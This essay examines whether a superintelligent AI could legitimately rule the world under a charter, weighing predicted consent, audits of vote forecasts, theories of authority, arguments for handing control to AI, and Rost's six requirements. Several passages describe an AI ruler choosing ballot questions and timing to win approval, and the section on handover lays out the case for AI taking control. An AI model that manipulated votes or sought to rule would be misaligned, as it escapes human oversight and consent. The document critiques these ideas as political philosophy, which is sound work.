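Human officials count the ballots in the world vote, but under predicted consent the candidate makes the forecast, judges whether it is accurate and announces that it has won. Courts don't let judges hear cases in which they have a stake, both because judges may be corrupt and because even an honest person may lean towards the convenient answer without noticing. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people who had to decide for their partners believed they should follow their partners' wishes, but could not entirely put their own aside.

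AI models may have a similar bias. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more willing than the people they simulated to accept algorithms in hiring, and considered targeted advertising less intrusive. If simulated voters are slightly more accepting of machines than real voters are, the error favours a superintelligence seeking to rule, even if nobody intended it.

A usurper could announce the same 80% forecast as a benevolent ruler, with the same assurances of accuracy, and the public could not tell the two rulers apart. A historian could expose Napoleon's invented votes because the real returns had survived, but a false forecast would leave no returns to find because no one would have voted.

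### Checking forecasts against real votes

As a check, rival companies could independently model the population, seal their forecasts and publish them on the same day. If the forecasts differed widely, nobody could claim a mandate. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the models, like rival interpreters of the charter, shared a flaw. If they all drifted towards the same generic answer, for example, they could agree and still wrongly predict the same dissenters' views.

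Officials could also audit the forecast with real votes. They might draw 10,000 adults by lot, keep the list secret so that the ruler could not take special care over them, and let them vote on paper. The sample would show total support to within about one percentage point but would reveal much less about individuals. Wang and colleagues explain that real answers can correct a forecast's average error but cannot supply information about particular people that the forecast lacked. Even if all 10,000 ballots matched the forecast, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 1.8 million adults worldwide, and nobody outside the sample would have voted.

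Supporters might propose using forecasts only for the 1.8 billion adults who stayed at home. If 80% of them would have voted yes, support would rise from 56% to 80% of all adults. There is some evidence that forecasts would improve the estimate. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Adding a language model's predictions to a random sample of participants gave a more accurate estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. But even if forecasts accurately predict what non-voters think, those people still haven't voted, and some may have stayed at home to avoid being counted.

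The Brazilian work suggests a better use for forecasts. Its 67 policies came from two rival programmes, and the models predicted people's choices more accurately than a rule that assumed everyone wanted their own side's whole programme. The charter also bundles its powers, and people could not vote on every possible combination. Forecasts could identify the few combinations with a real chance of wide support, perhaps one that covered pandemics but not criminal law, and people would then vote on those.

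Revel and Pénigaud defend this division of labour for AI systems that collect people's opinions and produce a statement of what the group thinks. They argue that such statements should help people find a direction, as a compass does, but should never bind them. Their first reason is that a group's will has no exact content to measure, since different fair procedures give different results. Second, everybody can see how a vote turns equal ballots into a result, but few could follow how a language model weighs millions of opinions, and "one cannot commit to something one does not understand". Third, people must be able to contest a decision and hold somebody responsible for it. Fourth, if the public regarded the system as superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to disagree with it, and trust would become blind deference. They compare government by such a system to Isaac Asimov's story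 *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer called Multivac interviews one voter and then decides who should run the country.

Some of these objections may become outdated. Revel and Pénigaud complain that language models invent justifications and cannot speak with one consistent voice, but a superintelligence might well overcome both problems. The second reason is also too strong if it means that people can never commit to what they don't understand, since patients do so every day. The point about contesting decisions holds however good the technology is, because people whose votes are predicted can't change them next time as voters can. They have to wait for the machine to predict something else.

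Even a forecast used only to inform a vote gives power to whoever controls it. A superintelligence that chose the ballot question could pick the one version of the charter voters would approve, and hold the vote on the day they were most likely to approve it. Human officials would have to choose the question, using forecasts from several systems that had no prospect of ruling, and the charter's opponents would need access to the same forecasts as its supporters.

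## Whether good rule needs consent, and whether any state has it

None of the substitutes for Ben's consent binds him, but the charter's supporters can ask why a ruler should need his consent. Nobody asked him whether he wanted his current government. Immigrants who swear an oath to become citizens have expressly consented to a state, but fewer than one in ten Americans has done so. If governing people without their consent is wrong, nearly every state wrongs nearly everyone in it, and a superintelligent ruler would be doing nothing unusual. If existing states are acceptable without consent, the ruler could be too.

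### Good states without authority

Simmons accepts that existing states lack authority over most of their subjects. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* he considers the usual grounds for a duty to obey the law and concludes that most citizens have no such duty. Consent could give a state authority, but hardly anybody has consented. This position, called philosophical anarchism, doesn't imply that people should overthrow the government. Even without the law, citizens would have duties not to kill, steal or endanger others, and they often have good reason to support what a decent state does.

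Simmons's essay *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) explains how a state can be good and still lack authority. To justify a state is to show that it is better to have it than not. Its legitimacy, which for Simmons includes a right to be obeyed, depends on its dealings with each subject. A state can therefore do a lot of good and still have no claim on a particular person, just as the institute has no claim on the philosophers it bills who never joined. The superintelligent ruler is assumed to govern very well, so it may be easier to justify than any state in history, but on Simmons's view it would still have no authority over Ben.

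Ben's present government may be in the same position, but that doesn't entitle the new ruler to replace it. If Ben's landlord doesn't own the house, a kinder landlord doesn't come to own it by taking over. People also commonly set a higher standard for changing rulers than for keeping an existing one. They don't expect Denmark to vote on whether to continue existing, but the UN's standard for colonies required a free and informed choice before a territory joined another state.

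Anyone who finds Simmons's conclusion too severe has to base the authority of states on something other than consent, and a superintelligent ruler might be able to claim the same basis.

### Authority without consent

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a basis for political obligation that does not require consent, now called the principle of fair play. It holds that when people restrict their freedom under common rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Nozick objected by imagining a neighbourhood whose residents set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining everyone. He thinks a man who has enjoyed listening from his window does not have to give up a day when his turn comes. George Klosko, a defender of fair play, answers that people can owe a share of the cost of benefits that everybody needs, such as national defence, even if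 they did not choose them.

Fair play supports a duty to obey Norway better than a duty to obey a superintelligent ruler, because people owe the duty to others who contribute. A Norwegian who evades tax leaves his neighbours to pay for the roads. If machines built the roads and staffed the hospitals, Ben's refusal to contribute might not raise anyone else's bill. The principle would still apply where a benefit depends on human restraint. If everyone else stays indoors during a quarantine and Ben goes out, he takes advantage of them. His neighbours can then fairly complain, and perhaps the ruler may enforce the quarantine, but this doesn't give Ben a duty to obey the ruler about everything else.

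Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions applies to people whether or not they have agreed to those institutions or benefited from them. A familiar objection is that it seems to give a Norwegian as much reason to support Sweden's institutions as Norway's, if both are equally just. A ruler of the whole planet would escape this objection, since there would be no other government to support. But Ben's parliament still exists on the day of the world vote, and if it is reasonably just, the duty requires him to support it against a charter that would abolish it. After a handover, people might owe the duty to the ruler instead, but the same would be true after a coup. The duty could therefore give people a reason to obey a just ruler already in power, but it can't justify putting one there.

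Christiano bases authority on democratic equality, which the charter would end by taking away everybody's vote. Supporters might reply that a perfectly impartial ruler would treat people more equally than any parliament does. But Christiano also requires, as Rost notes, that people be able to see that institutions treat them as equals. When Ana votes, she can easily see that her ballot counts the same as a billionaire's. If the ruler closes the hospital in her town and builds one 200 miles away, she may be unable to tell whether it weighed her interests exactly as it weighed everyone else's, even if it did.

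Raz's theory gives the ruler its best chance, because an authority can pass his test without anyone's agreement. It has to help people act better on their own reasons than they would without following it. The test applies person by person and subject by subject, so a state can have authority over drug safety but not over farming. Raz also excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, which presumably include choosing a spouse.

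The ruler would probably pass Raz's test on many more subjects than any government does, including drug doses, flood defences and perhaps monetary policy. The dispute is about whether lawmaking as a whole is like drug doses, where getting the right answer matters most, or like marriage, where choosing for oneself does. Ana could say that bad laws kill people and that she has only one vote among billions, so good laws matter more than her share in making them. Ben could say that laws settle how people live together, and that a community can value settling this for itself as much as a person values choosing a spouse. In either case, Raz's theory supports the ruler's authority only over a list of subjects and leaves the rest to human beings, which is much less than final authority.

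Rost thinks Evan Fox-Decent's theory is the most favorable to a limited AI authority. It treats the state as a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interests. On this theory, a state doesn't need consent, because a fiduciary can have authority over people who didn't choose it, as a guardian does over a child. But the theory also requires that the beneficiaries be able to assess the fiduciary's work and that the arrangement remain revocable, which the charter rules out from the start.

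### The case for handover

*Against Against Handover* separates handover from "successionism", the belief that AIs should take over even if they kill people or trample on human interests. Alexander calls successionism very bad. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think that aligned AIs, which reliably act for people's good, might serve those interests best if they were in control. The essay describes five possible arrangements, starting with the weakest.

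The weakest proposal addresses the danger that whoever commands an army of machines could abolish democracy. Splitting the command between a president, a legislative leader and the generals would let them seize power together, and he doubts that anyone will require 51% of voters to approve every military order. He therefore suggests building military AIs that are loyal to democracy itself. He concedes that this is already a form of handover, but points out that democracies today depend on human soldiers who believe in them.

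Under a stronger version, the US would amend its constitution so that an AI could run for president. Alexander imagines an election between four human politicians and a descendant of Anthropic's model Claude that is wiser than any of them, cannot lie and wants nothing for itself. He asks readers whether they would vote for it. In another arrangement, each voter trains an AI representative that votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate. She can overrule it at any time.

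Both of these arrangements involve consent, though in the presidential election only a majority consents. Suppose the AI becomes president with Ana's vote and against Ben's. Ana voted for it because it is wise, but its authority over Ben comes from the constitution. He had an equal vote, Congress and the courts can restrain the winner, and he can try again in four years. The personal representatives rely more on consent, because each voter appoints her own and can take back her vote. These are good reasons to accept a wise AI in an office that already has limits. They don't apply to the charter, which abolishes those limits and the next election.

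Alexander's strongest version, which he calls "God", is closer to the charter. Teslo quotes him as saying that if people had built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for humanity. The condition is that people trust the AI, but a patient can be fully satisfied that her surgeon is the best in the country without agreeing to an operation. Whose satisfaction counts also matters, since the builders could be satisfied long before Ben was.

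The most detailed plan for such a transfer is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The project expects the present race between companies to end with humans losing control or a tiny group commanding the world's only superintelligences. It puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30%, according to a Japanese trade report, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

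In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause new models, and most countries join a consortium by 2030. AI stays at about the level of top human experts through the 2030s while researchers learn to train honest, altruistic systems and verify that they are safe. From 2040 the limits loosen, AI advances to superintelligence, and people transfer control of infrastructure and armed forces to it, provided its safety has been established.

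In this plan, consent comes from governments, which negotiate the pause and join the consortium. A government could commit its state to a treaty, but on Locke's principles it could not hand its citizens over to a new ruler. ITmedia reports that the condition for the transfer itself is safety. Safety would remove most of the fear from Ben's refusal but would not turn it into agreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that some of his own writing went into the plan, so it isn't an independent second opinion in favour of handover.

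Estlund's warning that being an expert doesn't make someone a boss is a weak objection to the AI president, who becomes the boss by winning an election, but a strong one to "God". It also applies to Alexander's comparison of the state to a service provider. If robots collect a city's rubbish better than people do, the city should hire robots, but it can also dismiss them, and they don't decide what counts as rubbish.

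### Power that nobody else controls

Defenders sometimes describe a handover as a better use of a tool, which would leave the people behind the tool in charge. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that if a system only applies rules that somebody wrote for it, the people who installed it hold the power. But if the system can substantially affect people, could have acted otherwise and is not under anyone's effective control, it very likely holds power over those people itself. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already do to some extent.

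Lazar measures power by its degree (how much it can do to a person), its scope (how much of her life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people it covers). Norway's government has power of high degree and scope, but over fewer than six million people. The charter would put 8.3 billion people under one ruler, with no formal limit on which parts of their lives it could reach.

Lazar argues in a 2022 paper on duties of explanation that power on this scale is justified only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that whoever has it is using it legitimately and has the right to use it. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the part that computers played in them. A superintelligence would struggle to meet this condition. If nobody could follow its reasoning, its subjects could not make that judgement, and its rule would not be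 justified however good its decisions were.

A defender of rule by a superintelligence could point to juries, which in many countries give no reasons for their verdicts. People accept the verdicts because they can check who sat on the jury, what evidence it heard and whether anyone bribed it. The superintelligence could likewise publish its evidence and rules. This would be an improvement, but a jury disbands after one verdict, and a judge can overturn a conviction that no reasonable jury could have reached. A similar check on the superintelligence would require a court with final authority over its decisions and judges able to recognize an unreasonable one.

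### Rost's six requirements

Rost tests a much milder proposal than the charter. His imagined superintelligence has one specified job, such as monitoring a treaty. Human governments keep every other power, can suspend or dissolve its role, and must periodically reauthorize it. Rost also assumes that the superintelligence at least tries to do its job. He applies six requirements, and a proposal must meet all six to be adequate.

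| Requirement | Difficulty for a superintelligence with limited powers | Could it be solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can't judge justifications that they can't follow | Only with a new theory of legitimacy |
| Accountability | Openness, answerability and sanctions all weaken together | Perhaps, with technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Nobody has shown how to guarantee that it accepts correction | Perhaps, with technical progress |
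| Non-domination | It could interfere in people's lives at will, even if it never did | Only with a new theory of control |
| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest level that works) | Its successes keep enlarging its job | Perhaps, with better institutions |
| Resilience | Everything depends on one system | Perhaps, with several systems that check one another |

He counts failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience as structural, because they follow from the gap in ability and would appear however engineers built the system. The non-domination requirement comes from Philip Pettit, for whom freedom means having no master, not even a kind one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has objected to friendly AI on the same grounds.

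Rost's example of subsidiarity shows how weak a limit can be even when the two sides have similar abilities. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a proposed law deals with something countries should decide for themselves. If the objections amount to a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may then go ahead anyway. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to strike, and they won because the politics happened to favour them. The Commission withdrew the proposal, saying that it lacked support among national governments.

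In ordinary institutions, one requirement can fail without affecting the others. A central bank may explain itself badly and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its governor. Rost argues that a superintelligence would weaken several protections at once, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people being able to evaluate the ruler. The failures on his list are therefore not separate pieces of evidence. If people found a reliable way to evaluate a superintelligence, many of these failures would become less severe.

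In his preprint, Rost considers the objection that his result was inevitable. The requirements come from democratic and republican theory, and a being that nobody can understand seems bound to fail them. He replies that the requirements gave varied results when he applied them to existing institutions. Central banks did well on accountability, while the use of a secret algorithm in sentencing did badly on legitimacy. That shows that the test can tell human institutions apart, but not that any superintelligence could pass it.

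He also replies that each failure may reveal a limit in the theory rather than a fault in the proposal. This reply is more persuasive because it leaves the question open. Someone who judges governments purely by results could accept his whole analysis of non-domination and deny that it matters, but she would still need a way to check the ruler's results.

No existing institution satisfies all six requirements perfectly either, as he acknowledges. If failing one were enough to condemn a ruler, every state would fail his test, much as every state fails the consent test. His test is more useful for showing how far a superintelligence would fall short of requirements that states nearly meet.

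### Whether the ruler should face a stricter test

People put up with states they never agreed to partly because they have other protections. Some can leave, and some can vote the government out. Rival powers limit what it can do, and no government lasts forever. The charter would remove all of these protections, which is a reason to ask for much more agreement beforehand. Defenders of the charter have a reply about each protection.

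People could not leave for a country with a different ruler, but this is a smaller change than it sounds. Fewer than one person in twenty lives outside the country where they were born, and many who want to leave can't get a visa. The ruler could open every border, which would give a poor farmer more choice of where to live than he has now, but no choice of who rules him.

Many people can't replace their rulers today either. A Saudi woman can't vote in a national election, and she might gain a great deal by exchanging a king for a benevolent machine. This is probably the defender's best point, because it shows that some people would give up much more than others under the charter. But it is a reason to prefer the machine to a king, not to Norway's parliament, which the charter would also replace.

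One of the main attractions of a single ruler is an end to wars between rival powers. Those rivals may disappear even without a charter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* sets out an argument that the first project to build an AI as capable as humans could become a de facto world government, because its board would control the systems that went on to become superintelligent. If that is likely, refusing the charter might not preserve any rivals. But people who fear this outcome can try to prevent it. AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies in many countries to catch up with the leaders, and wants countries to be able to destroy one another's computing hardware. Its plan for reaching superintelligence safely depends on having rivals, whether or not they survive afterwards.

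The defender can also question whether permanence is a disadvantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that each human government lasts 20 years and has a 10% chance of being tyrannical. Over a thousand years, a country would have 50 governments. On average, five would be tyrannical, for a total of 100 years of tyranny, and the chance of avoiding tyranny altogether would be about half of one percent. If voters had good evidence that a superintelligent ruler had only a 1% chance of being tyrannical and would last the whole thousand years, the average would be 10 years of tyranny.

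A handover could also happen in stages. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about *AI 2040*, say it describes a decade before superintelligence in which people keep the whole process reversible. By the end of that decade, people would know far more about the ruler than today's voters could.

The averages leave out how differently tyranny would arrive under the two systems. Under human governments it comes in 20-year stretches, usually while other countries are free and can take in refugees, and people sometimes learn from it how to write a better constitution. Under the charter there is a 99% chance that it never comes and a 1% chance that it comes to everyone for a thousand years, with nobody outside to help. Ana may reasonably think this a good gamble, and Ben may refuse it without being mistaken about the odds. A superintelligence could tell them both exactly how large the risk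 was, but that wouldn't settle whether either of them ought to take it, or give anyone else the right to take it for them.
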